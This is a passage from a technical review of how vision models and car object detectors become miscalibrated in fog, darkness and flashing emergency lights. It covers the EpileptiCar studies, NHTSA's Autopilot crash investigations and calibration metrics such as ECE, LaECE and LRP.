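The drift also doesn't make a classifier abstain. Kang and colleagues set up a task with 1 point for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 80%. A network trained to predict the points for each choice abstained more often as the images became less familiar. A standard classifier that returned its most likely class almost never abstained, because one class still has the highest score even when all the scores are low. For it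 to abstain in those cases, someone would have to add a threshold.

For an object detector, the cautious constant could be dangerous. Most locations a detector examines contain no object. If one in a thousand contains a car, the best constant score for "car" is about 0.001, far below any usual detection threshold. A detector that drifted toward that score would miss objects. This is only an inference from Kang and colleagues' result, since they didn't test detectors.

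Architecture also affects how quickly calibration worsens as images degrade. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* tested networks on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial blur, compression and other damage at five levels of severity. Calibration declined more slowly in two newer families of networks that don't use convolutions, including vision transformers, than in the others. In most families, larger networks were better calibrated than smaller ones on damaged images but slightly worse calibrated on clean ones.

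### Two small models in simulated darkness

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, July 2026) shows how far a model's confidence can diverge from its accuracy. Ferdous asked Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM, two models with about 2 billion parameters each, to name the dish in each of 100 food photographs, choosing from four options. Ferdous repeated the test with six kinds of artificial damage to the photographs, each at three strengths. Including the clean images, this made 19 conditions and 3,800 answers.

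The study used two confidence scores. Stated confidence is the number a model writes when asked how sure it is. Internal confidence is the average probability the model assigns to the pieces of text in its answer. The low-light images had reduced brightness and added noise, and the glare images had increased brightness.

| Brightness | Qwen2-VL accuracy | SmolVLM accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.99 | 0.97 |
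| × 0.5, with noise | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| × 0.3, with noise | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| × 0.15, with noise | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| × 1.6 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| × 2.2 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| × 3.0 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

In the darkest condition, Qwen2-VL did no better than guessing, which would be right 25% of the time. Its accuracy fell by 0.77, but its stated confidence fell by only 0.029, to 0.87, and its internal confidence by 0.057. SmolVLM's internal confidence fell from 0.94 to 0.84, while its accuracy fell by 0.55. SmolVLM almost never stated a confidence, whatever the prompt.

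Qwen2-VL's internal confidence helped identify errors in milder conditions. Its error-detection AUROC was 0.92 at 30% brightness and 0.91 under the strongest glare. At 15% brightness it fell to 0.62, with a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.75, which includes chance. The AUROC of 0.92 on clean images means little because it rests on about one error. Stated confidence was mostly near chance at identifying errors, and rescaling it with a factor fitted on clean images widened the gap between confidence and accuracy in the dark.

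Noise probably caused much of the collapse, because an ordinary 8-bit image darkened to 15% brightness still has about 38 levels of grey, which should be enough to show a plate of food. The glare test was mild compared with a headlamp at night. Multiplying the brightness saturates pale areas but adds no streaks, ghosts or veil of stray light, and a dish that fills the frame is easier to recognise than a distant car.

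The study has a single author, one set of photographs and about 100 answers per condition, so small differences between conditions are unreliable, but the fall from 0.99 to 0.22 is too large to be chance. The nearly constant stated confidence may be partly due to the prompt, which included a sample answer with a confidence of 85. The models also had to choose a dish, so the study can't show whether they would have declined to answer if allowed.

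### Confidence against visibility in metres

In an October 2026 preprint, Fauzan and Surya gave five small vision-language models the chance to decline and measured the loss of visibility in metres. They used 1,000 everyday photographs with simulated fog, and a second version with simulated clear ocean water. They put a red box around one object and asked each model to choose the object's name from four options.

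In their fog model, an object at distance z keeps a share t of its own light, and the rest of what the camera receives is a uniform veil B:

image = t × scene + (1 − t) × B, with t = exp(−3.912 z / V)

V is the visibility, the distance at which a black object's contrast falls to 2%. The researchers reduced V from 250 m to 1.95 m in eight steps. For an object 13.8 m away, the typical depth in their photographs, t is 42% when V is 62.5 m, 3% at 15.6 m and 0.1% at 7.8 m. As t approaches zero, every image approaches B, so the argument about black images also applies to fog. Flare veils a scene too, but the veil from fog thickens with distance, and fog also dims the object.

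To measure the lag between accuracy and confidence, they found the visibility at which each had fallen halfway from its value on clear images to chance. They called the lag the blind-spot width:

W = log₁₀(V_acc / V_aware)

V_acc is the visibility at which accuracy has fallen halfway, and V_aware is the visibility at which confidence has fallen halfway. W is 0 if the two are equal and 1 if the fog has to become ten times as thick for confidence to fall halfway too. Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy was 0.99 on clear images and fell to its halfway point, 0.62, at a visibility of 12.4 m. Its internal confidence never fell below 0.80, even in the thickest fog, where visibility was 1.95 m. V_aware is therefore below 1.95 m, and W is at least log₁₀(12.4/1.95), or 0.80.

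| Model | Accuracy, clear → 1.95 m | Internal confidence, clear → 1.95 m | Internal confidence, grey image | W in fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.99 → 0.25 | 1.00 → 0.81 | 0.82 | at least 0.80 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.98 → 0.24 | 0.98 → 0.68 | 0.69 | at least 0.86 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.96 → 0.29 | 1.00 → 0.79 | 0.80 | at least 0.83 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.99 → 0.31 | 1.00 → 0.84 | 0.84 | at least 0.79 |
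| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.85 → 0.25 | 0.70 → 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.07 |

For the first four models, halving confidence took fog at least six times as thick as halving accuracy did. The problem is probably worse than a lag, because thicker fog would be unlikely to lower confidence much further. Each model's confidence in the thickest fog almost equalled its confidence on a plain grey image with no scene in it. These confidence levels are far from cautious. If the drift that Kang and colleagues describe were complete, a model choosing among four equally likely options would give each about 0.25.

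SmolVLM2 was the exception, because its confidence fell almost together with its accuracy, with a W of 0.07, or a factor of about 1.2 in visibility. Its confidence was 15 percentage points below its accuracy on clear images, but in the thickest fog its confidence of 0.38 was 13 points above its accuracy. Fauzan and Surya call the model underconfident throughout, which does not fit the result in the thickest fog.

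The visibilities in metres depend on distances that another network estimated from each photograph, with no check on their scale, but W is a ratio and does not depend on that scale. The study also showed that ImageNet-C, a standard test, can miss the failure entirely. Its five levels of fog corresponded to visibilities of 55 to 110 m, where every model's accuracy stayed within 5 points of its value on clear images. For fog at least, good calibration on ImageNet-C is little evidence of how well a network is calibrated on images it can't read.

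When the list of answers included "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", the four confident models chose it for 85% to 97% of the questions in fog with a visibility of 7.8 m. Softmax could then weigh the object names against an answer that didn't name an object. The wording mattered for Qwen3-VL-2B, which chose a shorter option, "I don't know", only 53% of the time in the same fog. SmolVLM2 chose the longer option for 96% of the questions about clear images, so the option was useless as a warning for that model.

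Offering "I cannot tell" as an answer hardly helped with yes-or-no questions. The researchers asked whether the object in the box was, for example, a car, and the right answer was "yes" half the time. In the thickest fog, the four confident models were right half the time, but their internal confidence was 0.92 to 1.00. At least three of them answered "no" to almost every question. Even SmolVLM2's confidence no longer followed its accuracy. When "I cannot tell" was offered, the four confident models chose it for at most 1% of the questions at 1.95 m.

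## How emergency lights make a detector's score swing

A flashing light spoils only some of the images a camera takes, unlike fog or darkness, which can spoil them all. A detector's score for the same parked car can therefore drop and recover about once a second. Feldman, Shams and colleagues released the main study of this effect, EpileptiCar, in 2024, with footage from five dashboard cameras sold as driver-assistance products. The 2025 version, PaniCar, added the front cameras of a Tesla Model 3 and of a car from a maker it calls "manufacturer C".

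### Recording a car with its lights on and off

Feldman and colleagues filmed a white Honda Civic with blue and red lights on its roof, for 15 seconds with the lights off and 15 with them on. They ran four detectors on every frame. YOLOv9, SSD and RetinaNet find and classify objects in a single pass, while Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them. All four were trained on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs.

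The scores for the car stayed above 0.9 with the emergency lights off, but all four detectors' scores fluctuated when the lights were on, and those of YOLOv9, SSD and Faster R-CNN dipped below 0.4. A dip below 0.4 doesn't always cause a miss, because a threshold of 0.25 would still keep a box scored 0.35.

The researchers then filmed a car with blue lights using all seven driver-assistance cameras and a Samsung phone. SSD's score again fell below 0.4 with the lights on, and it was steadier with the lights off in most of the recordings. The researchers used the products only to record video, so they did not test the makers' own detection software.

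They attribute the swings to flare, which changes the car's colours in the image. The car's colours did differ between the two Tesla frames that SSD scored 0.98 and 0.03. However, a change in the camera's exposure would also alter them, and two frames aren't enough to tell the two causes apart.

The choice of lights made a large difference to the score. The researchers used the same dashboard camera to film two sets of lights, one blue and one blue-red, in all seven of each set's flashing patterns. Faster R-CNN scored the car above 0.9 in about 90% of frames with the blue set, but 20% of its scores were below 0.4 with the blue-red set. Colour is unlikely to be the whole reason, because a separate test with blue, yellow and red lights found wide swings with each. The two sets came from different sellers and may also have differed in brightness.

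### The score follows the lamp

To find out what drove the swings, the researchers used a Fourier transform, which splits a varying signal into regular oscillations and gives the strength of each. The scores of all four detectors had a peak near 1.3 Hz, or 1.3 cycles a second, when the lights were on but not when they were off. The researchers then pointed a photodiode, a sensor that turns light into a voltage, at the lamp in a laboratory and found the same peak. Faster R-CNN's scores for a white, a silver, a yellow and a red car also had a peak near 1.3 Hz.

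This is good evidence that the lamp's flashing sets the timing of the score's swings, but it doesn't show how far the score falls. A score that moved only between 0.92 and 0.98 could produce a clear peak without causing a miss. The 1.3 Hz recording used the blue lights, under which Faster R-CNN lost few frames in the pattern test. The peak also doesn't settle the question about flare, because automatic exposure would follow the lamp too.

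### Darkness, exposure and distance

The researchers tested other conditions with the phone, usually 5 m from a grey Ford Fiesta. They made ten recordings at 15-minute intervals as daylight faded. All four detectors' scores stayed high when there was enough daylight or the emergency lights were off, but became unstable when it was dark and the lights were on. Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in the brightest recording and 0.59 in the darkest, which fits the earlier calculation of how flare lowers contrast at night. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would still have kept the car in every frame of the darkest recording.

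Longer exposures, up to 1/30 of a second, widened the swings, so camera designers who lengthen the exposure to catch every pulse of an LED tail light could make a car under flashing lights harder to detect. Higher gain narrowed the swings, which is harder to explain because gain multiplies the light from the car and the flare equally. The phone's later processing may be responsible, but so may chance, because the researchers made only one recording with the lights on at each setting.

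Faster R-CNN's average score was highest at 10 m. At 3 m, the lights saturated much of the image. At 30 m, the car filled only 0.9% of the frame, and the lights hid it. In the worst frames at both 3 m and 30 m, the detector missed the car.

None of these distances is long enough for a motorway. A car travelling at 100 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 48 m to stop, even if braking starts at once. The tests therefore didn't measure the score at the distances where a car would have to start braking.

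### Why averaging over frames helps less than expected

Driving software often combines several frames before it acts, so that a good frame can make up for a bad one. This works well when a miss in one frame doesn't make a miss in the next more likely, but under a flashing light, misses occur in clusters.

The dashboard camera in the 1.3 Hz test records 24 frames a second. One cycle of the lamp lasts 0.77 seconds, or about 18 frames, and a car at 100 km/h travels 21 m in that time. If the score is below the threshold for 40% of each cycle, the detector loses about seven frames in a row, during which the car travels more than 8 m. If each frame instead had an independent 40% chance of a miss, the chance of losing seven given frames in a row would be 0.4⁷, or about 0.2%.

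The table compares the two cases, treating the cycle as exactly 18 frames with one gap of seven. It gives the chance that a run of frames starting at a random moment contains no detection.

| Frames in the run | Flashing light | Independent misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 40% |
| 3 | 28% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 17% | 1.0% |
| 7 | 5.6% | 0.16% |
| 8 | 0% | 0.07% |

The share of single frames lost is almost the same in both columns. But an engineer who assumed frames were lost independently would expect a five-frame check to fail 1% of the time, when it would actually fail 17%.

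Averaging the scores has the same weakness. If the score is 0.9 for 11 frames and 0.1 for the next seven, a five-frame average still falls to 0.1 in every cycle. An average over all 18 frames stays at 0.59, which would pass a threshold of 0.5, but the software would need a full cycle to compute it. In that time the car would travel another 21 m.

A faster camera doesn't solve the problem. At 60 frames a second, the same gap contains about 18 frames, but it still lasts 0.3 seconds. When Feldman and colleagues varied the phone's frame rate from 24 to 120 frames a second, the range of scores stayed the same.

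Feldman and colleagues added three object trackers (OC-SORT, DeepSORT and ByteTrack) to Faster R-CNN and found that none compensated for the lost detections. In principle, trackers should help more than a simple average. A tracker predicts where each known object will appear in the next frame and matches new boxes to those predictions. Many trackers keep an unmatched object on their list for a set number of frames, and a second or so would cover a gap of 0.3 seconds.

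That result is weaker than it sounds, because the trackers were judged by the confidence score over time. A tracker mainly links boxes rather than correcting their scores, so the score can collapse while the tracker still keeps the car on its list. Braking depends more on whether the car stays on that list through the gap, which the score curves don't show. A tracker also can't list a car that the detector hasn't yet found, which could be a problem when the car first comes into view.

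### Removing the flare before detection

Another approach is to remove flare from each frame before it reaches the detector. The researchers tested four published methods on YouTube videos of emergency vehicles. HTNN removes flare with a single network. ILFR locates the flare, removes it and corrects the colours. Flare7K was trained on 7,000 synthetic flares, and Flare7K++ adds 962 recorded ones. The delays below are for an RTX 3090 graphics card and exclude the detector's running time.

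| Method | Added delay | Mean score, Faster R-CNN | Mean score, YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 ms | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| HTNN | 19 ms | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Flare7K | 70 ms | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Flare7K++ | 70 ms | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| ILFR | 167 ms | 0.44 | 0.50 |

All four methods lowered Faster R-CNN's mean score, and the best of them raised YOLOv3's by only 0.01. Developers usually judge flare removal by how closely the result resembles a clean photograph, but a closer resemblance doesn't guarantee that a detector will recognise the car. The methods also appear to shrink each frame from 1280 × 720 pixels to 512 × 512, which would remove detail from a distant car.

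At 30 frames a second, software has 33 ms to process each frame. Three of the methods take longer than that before detection starts. HTNN and YOLOv3 together take about 40 ms on this card and about 28 ms on the faster RTX 6000. HTNN could therefore run in real time on better hardware, but it would not raise the scores.

### Training a detector on flashing lights

The researchers' own remedy, Caracetamol, combines flare removal with further training. BDD100K has no night scenes with emergency lights, so they added artificial ones to its night images. They used a short script to paint blurred red or blue lights at random positions. They also used a CycleGAN, a pair of networks that learn to convert images between two collections without matched examples. One network learned to add emergency lights, and the other, which became Caracetamol's denoiser, learned to remove them.

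In the full design, a copy of the detector trained further on these images (fine-tuned) runs on the denoised frame, while the original runs on the untouched frame. A final step merges their results, so the car keeps every detection from the original detector. The 2024 design had no denoiser and began with a classifier that checked for flashing lights.

This table gives mean scores on the YouTube videos after fine-tuning on the images from the script. The range is the average highest score minus the average lowest score.

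| Detector | Original | Fine-tuned only | Denoiser only | Both | Range, original → both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.69 → 0.23 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.73 → 0.53 |
| SSD | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.65 → 0.70 |

The denoiser alone did not raise any detector's mean score. Almost all of Faster R-CNN's gain came from fine-tuning, while YOLOv3 needed both fine-tuning and the denoiser. SSD gained only 0.07, and its range grew slightly. For all three detectors, fine-tuning on the CycleGAN's images worked less well than fine-tuning on the script's images, even though the script painted cruder lights. YOLOv3 reached only 0.48 with the CycleGAN's images and the denoiser.

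Caracetamol's denoiser takes 5 ms on the RTX 3090. Including the denoiser, the fine-tuned YOLOv3 takes 26 ms per frame and Faster R-CNN takes 37 ms, so YOLOv3 is fast enough for a camera at 30 frames a second but Faster R-CNN is slightly too slow. These times appear to exclude the original detector, which the full design also runs. Running both copies of YOLOv3 one after the other on the same card would take about 47 ms per frame, or 21 frames a second.

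The CycleGAN was also trained on about 1,000 images from the same YouTube collection as the test images. If frames from one video appeared in both training and testing, the results would be better than on new footage.

### Higher scores are not better calibration

This evaluation measures only confidence: the mean, lowest and highest scores, the range, and the share of scores above 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. A detector can improve on all of these measures except the highest score without getting better at telling a car from the background.

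YOLOv3's average lowest score rose from 0.18 to 0.59 with Caracetamol, its mean rose from 0.50 to 0.71, and its average highest score fell from 0.86 to 0.82. A simple formula can produce nearly the same numbers. If z is the logit behind a sigmoid score, replace it with

z′ = 0.35z + 0.9

| Score before | Score after |
|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.18 | 0.59 |
| 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 0.33 |

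The formula uses no information from the image and keeps the boxes in the same order. It makes the car's scores higher and steadier, but it also raises the scores of background boxes from 0.01 to 0.33, above a threshold of 0.25. The detector would then report objects all over an empty road. Nothing suggests that fine-tuning did this to YOLOv3, but the published measures can't rule it out.

To test for false positives, the researchers could run the original and fine-tuned versions of the detector on night scenes with flashing lights but no car beneath them, such as a lamp on a barrier or its reflection in a shop window, and count the boxes above the threshold. They could then set each version's threshold so that both gave the same number of false alarms, and compare how many real cars each one found. If the fine-tuned version found more, it would have learned to distinguish cars better.

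Testing calibration would also require checking whether about 71% of the boxes scored 0.71 contained a car, and likewise for other scores. In videos where a car is always present, a higher score always looks like an improvement. Across scenes with and without cars, raising the scores might turn underconfidence into overconfidence.

The training images may offer some protection. The script placed lights at random, so many probably appeared where there was no car. That would make the detector less likely to mistake a flashing light for a car, but the study doesn't measure how well this worked.

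False alarms also cause problems on the road. Ben-Gurion University's *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car's Automated Driving System*, a copy of a WIRED article about the 2024 version, gives the example of a car that brakes hard for a cardboard box.

### The Autopilot crashes

The researchers began this work because of a series of crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit stationary emergency vehicles. Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps a distance from the vehicle in front. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in August 2021. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) lists eleven crashes since January 2018. Most happened after dark, at scenes with emergency lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board.

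A month later, Tesla sent some of its cars a software update designed to recognise flashing emergency lights in low light, alert the driver and change the car's speed. Such an update could help even when the detector's score for the vehicle drops sharply, because it uses the flashing itself as a sign of danger. NHTSA (2021) sent Tesla a letter that October asking whether it would file a recall for the update and, if not, why not. It also asked Tesla to assess whether the update would have changed the outcome of each crash.

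By June 2022, the investigation covered 16 such crashes, some with road-maintenance trucks. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reports that the cars gave a collision warning just before impact in most cases and that automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. So many of the cars registered an obstacle, but too late. Where video was available, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of 8 seconds. In all eleven crashes with further data, the car recorded the driver's hands on the wheel, but no driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact.

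The crash is harder to explain by a swinging score alone, because a light flashing at 1.3 Hz completes about ten cycles in those 8 seconds. If the score had recovered in each cycle, the detector would have reported the vehicle about ten times before the crash. The car would have failed to brake only if its software had discarded those brief detections or the score had stayed low throughout, perhaps because the vehicle was still far away.

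The 16 crashes also can't show whether Autopilot hits vehicles with flashing lights more often than vehicles without them. NHTSA removed one crash from the group because the vehicle had no lights on and was parked out of traffic. A comparison would require counts of how often Teslas safely passed stationary vehicles with and without lights.

NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. Its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) classifies 467 of them as relevant, including 211 in which the front of a Tesla hit something in its path. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with suitable data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least 5 seconds before impact. In 82% of 135 frontal crashes, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

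The regulator concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. It also wrote that crashes were often severe when an inattentive driver met a situation "outside of Autopilot's object or event detection response capabilities". That acknowledges a failure by the system as well as the driver. Inattention doesn't explain why the car itself failed to brake, and the published findings don't trace that failure to flashing lights or low confidence scores.

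Tesla's recall of December 2023 covered about 2 million cars and dealt with the driver's side of the problem. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists its five parts:

- an optional way to switch Autopilot on with a single pull of the stalk, intended to reduce confusion about which functions are active
- stricter attention requirements near traffic lights and signs away from highways
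- closer monitoring just after a driver switches Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings
- larger and more prominent alerts

None of these affects how the car detects a parked vehicle. By May 2024, NHTSA had counted 20 crashes in cars with the new software, nine of them frontal. When its test centre covered the camera, it found no difference between the old and new software in when the driver warnings began. The agency opened a further inquiry into whether the recall had worked. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), about 99% of the cars had received the software by January 2026.

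Feldman and colleagues did not test Tesla's detector or have the crash footage, and they could not say why the radar on some of the cars had missed the vehicles. They sent their findings to NHTSA and Tesla. NHTSA replied that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights in certain circumstances, but did not name them. Tesla replied that its reward programme for security flaws did not cover hostile changes to a car's surroundings. It did not say whether ordinary emergency lights affect its detector.

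No independent group appears to have published a replication as of October 2026. The closest related work, by Domeke and colleagues, did not measure confidence scores. Carmakers could test the effect by replaying night footage through their own detectors and recording the score for every frame.

RTTNews' *U.S. Auto Safety Agency Orders Autonomous Vehicle Developers To Address Emergency Response* (2026) reports that NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless cars in July 2026 about a "clear pattern" of vehicles driving into emergency scenes. The letter listed failures to react properly to flashing lights, but also to cones, smoke and fire, so a swinging confidence score could account for only part of the pattern.

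On 13 October 2026, a Tesla entered a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Emergency lights, flares and cones marked the scene. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), the driver told investigators he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving, another of Tesla's driver-assistance systems, switched on. Investigators had not confirmed that the system was active or established whether the lights had affected what the car detected.

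## How miscalibration under bad lighting is measured

To check whether a detector's scores are calibrated at night, engineers need night images with every object labeled. They match the detector's boxes to those objects, mark each box right or wrong, and compare the results with the scores. Several measures reduce this comparison to one number, but a detector can do well on any of them while missing half the cars in the images.

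### Four measures on 100 night detections

Suppose a detector returns 100 boxes on a set of night images. Sixty have scores averaging 0.95, and 33 of these (55%) are correct. The other 40 have scores averaging 0.60, and 20 of these (50%) are correct.

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by score and averages the gap between score and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

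ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total, accuracy_b is the share of the bin that is correct and confidence_b is its mean score. With one bin for each group of boxes,

ECE = 0.6 × |0.55 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.50 − 0.60| = 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.28

The expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.28 means that the scores are off by 28 percentage points on average. ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, so an underconfident detector could have the same ECE. It also gives more weight to bins that contain more boxes. *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2021) cites the view that a detector's scores should be calibrated even when few boxes share them, and reports two alternatives. The average calibration error weights every bin equally and is 0.25 here. The maximum calibration error is the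 error in the worst bin, which is 0.40 here.

Small samples inflate ECE. If 100 predictions are spread evenly over ten bins, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.10, even for a perfectly calibrated model. With 10,000 predictions, this falls to about 0.01. Lane describes estimating this effect with consistency resampling, which can keep the scores and draw new right and wrong answers as if the scores were calibrated. For the 100 night boxes, this would give an average ECE of about 0.04, so their ECE of 0.28 is far more than chance would produce.

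A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its mean score. Points on the diagonal are calibrated, and points below it are overconfident. Both night bins fall below the line, but their 95% error bars are wide, at 55% ± 13 points and 50% ± 15 points. The scores near 0.95 are clearly overconfident, while those near 0.60 might be calibrated. Unlike ECE, the diagram shows which scores are miscalibrated, but a bin of five boxes looks as important as a bin of 5,000 unless the diagram also shows bin sizes. Opposite errors within a bin can also cancel out. Lane describes a version that splits each bin into two groups of images with different accuracy, and a tester could split each bin by whether the emergency lights were on.

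The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each score s and its outcome y, which is 1 for a correct box and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (s_i − y_i)²

If every night box has its group's mean score, the Brier score is 0.35. Lower is better, and giving every box a score of 0.53, the overall share correct, would achieve 0.25. The detector's scores are therefore worse than no information about individual boxes. The Brier score can be split into three parts:

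Brier = calibration error − separation + difficulty = 0.100 − 0.001 + 0.249

Calibration error is the average squared gap between score and accuracy. Separation measures how far each bin's accuracy is from the overall accuracy. Difficulty is p(1 − p), where p is the overall share correct. It complicates comparisons between day and night because two perfectly calibrated detectors can have different Brier scores. A detector that gives every box a score of 0.95 and is right 95% of the time has a Brier score of 0.05, while one that gives every box 0.50 and is right half the time has a Brier score of 0.25.

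The error-detection AUROC for the night boxes is 0.52, close to chance, because the high-scoring boxes are right only slightly more often than the others. AUROC ignores the size of the scores, so it can't show overconfidence. It is also undefined when there are no errors, as in some conditions of Ferdous's study. On clean images, Qwen2-VL's stated and internal confidence had almost the same reliability diagram, but their AUROCs were 0.49 and 0.92. The 95% interval for the stated confidence was narrow, at 0.47 to 0.51, but it rests on a single error. Redrawing 100 answers with replacement leaves out that error about 37% of the time and otherwise reuses it.

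### Objects that have no score

Suppose the same night images also contain 50 objects for which the detector returned no box. If each correct box belongs to a different object, the detector found 53 of the 103 objects.

| Case | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Objects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 boxes, nothing missed | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 100% |
| Same boxes, 50 objects missed | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 51% |
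| 50 missed, scores changed to 0.55 and 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 51% |

The missed objects don't affect the first three measures. Replacing each score with its group's accuracy, as in the last row, brings ECE to zero but doesn't detect more objects or make errors easier to spot.

Giving each missed object a score of zero would raise the ECE in the example to (28 + 50)/150, or 0.52. But a detector also returns nothing at thousands of empty locations, where zero is the right score. Including 10,000 of these locations lowers ECE to 78/10,150, or less than 0.01. The result then depends mostly on how many empty locations the evaluator counts. This is a problem for *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022), which recommends measures that include background predictions because the usual ones leave them out.

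Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, showed on COCO that detectors' calibration error can fall without the detectors improving. They added dummy boxes to each image, up to a total of 500, each one pixel in size with a score of zero. The dummy boxes could not match any object, so their scores were perfectly calibrated and lowered the overall error. Real detectors produce similar clutter. One called ATSS returned an average of 86 boxes per image, though the images contained only 7.3 objects on average.

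It is safer to report missed objects separately or to include them in a penalty. Taylor and colleagues use a penalty of 1 for each false alarm and λ for each missed object. If λ is 10, the 100 night boxes, which include 47 false alarms, have a total penalty of 47 when no objects are missed and 547 when 50 are. The scores affect this total only by determining which boxes pass the threshold, so it can't replace a calibration measure.

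### Calibration measures for detectors

Detection ECE (D-ECE) replaces accuracy in the ECE formula with precision. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, which introduced D-ECE, also bins boxes by position and size. For one detector on COCO, the error grew towards the edges of the image, where a pedestrian stepping into the road first appears. Averaging the error over the whole image can hide this increase.

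*Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection* (Pathiraja, Gunawardhana and Khan, 2023) calculates D-ECE using the box's position and size as well as its score, while *Cal-DETR* (Munir, Khan and colleagues, 2023) uses the same name for a measure that bins by score alone. Two published D-ECE figures may therefore measure different things. Extra dimensions also need far more data, because ten bins each for score, horizontal position, vertical position, width and height make 100,000 bins. For studying lighting, ten score bins and five levels of brightness around the box would be more practical, since they make only 50 bins.

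D-ECE treats a box that barely passes the overlap test as equal to one that fits perfectly. Oksuz and colleagues therefore proposed the localisation-aware ECE (LaECE), which compares the mean score with precision multiplied by the average overlap of the correct boxes:

LaECE for one class = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − precision_b × overlap_b|

Localisation-aware expected calibration error (LaECE) compares a detector's confidence with its precision multiplied by the average overlap between correct boxes and their objects. It is computed with 25 bins and averaged over classes, so that common classes don't dominate. Suppose, for a simple example with one class, that a detector's night boxes fall into only two bins. The first holds 60% of the boxes, with an average confidence of 0.95 and a precision of 0.55. The second holds the other 40%, with an average confidence of 0.60 and a precision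 of 0.50. If the correct boxes overlap their objects by 0.8 on average in each bin, the confidences should be 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44 and 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.40. The gaps are therefore 0.51 and 0.20, and LaECE is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.4 × 0.20, or about 0.39.

In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) removed the minimum overlap from LaECE and called the result LaECE₀. They show a street image in which two detection boxes overlap their cars by 0.74 and 0.48. With the usual minimum of 0.5, the ideal confidence scores are 1 and 0 under D-ECE, and 0.74 and 0 under LaECE. Under LaECE₀ they are 0.74 and 0.48, so a loose box on a real car no longer has a target of zero.

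For braking, though, it may matter more whether a car is there than how well the box fits. In the threshold rule p ≥ 1/(1 + λ), p is the probability that an object exists. To be calibrated under LaECE₀, a detector that is always right about a car's presence but fits its boxes loosely would have to give scores of about 0.5. D-ECE with a low minimum overlap comes closer to measuring whether scores match the probability that an object exists.

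Overlap also penalizes small box errors more heavily when objects are distant and so look small. If a box 80 pixels square is 3 pixels too far right and 3 too low, its overlap is still 0.86. The same error on a box 8 pixels square leaves an overlap of only 0.24, which counts as a wrong detection. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) raises this problem for people who appear tiny in infrared drone images, and replaces overlap with a measure that doesn't depend on size. A detector tested on distant cars at night could appear overconfident partly because of small errors in its boxes.

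### Scoring the boxes that the car would use

Kuzucu and colleagues object mainly that researchers often measure calibration and accuracy on different boxes. Researchers usually compute D-ECE on boxes scoring at least 0.30, but they measure accuracy by average precision (AP), the area under the precision-recall curve, using the 100 highest-scoring boxes in each image. The braking software may receive a different set of boxes from either of these.

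The choice of confidence threshold can change which detector appears best calibrated. In one comparison of five detectors, the one with the highest D-ECE at a threshold of 0.30 had the lowest at 0.70. In the night example, raising the threshold from 0.30 to 0.70 removes the 40 lower-scoring boxes, which raises ECE from 0.28 to 0.40 and leaves 20 more real objects undetected.

AP doesn't help to choose a threshold, because it is highest when the detector keeps every box. Kuzucu and colleagues instead use the localisation-recall-precision error (LRP):

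LRP = (false alarms + missed objects + total box error) / (false alarms + missed objects + correct boxes)

Each correct box adds an error between 0, for a perfect fit, and 1, for a box that only just passes the overlap test. If the correct night boxes have an average error of 0.4 and no objects are missed, LRP is (47 + 0 + 21.2)/100, or 0.68. With 50 missed objects, it is 118.2/150, or 0.79. Kuzucu and colleagues use a separate set of images to choose the threshold with the lowest LRP for each class, then measure calibration and accuracy on the boxes that remain.

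The table gives their results for Deformable DETR with uncorrected scores. They trained this detector on Cityscapes, a set of street images. Both errors are percentages, and lower is better.

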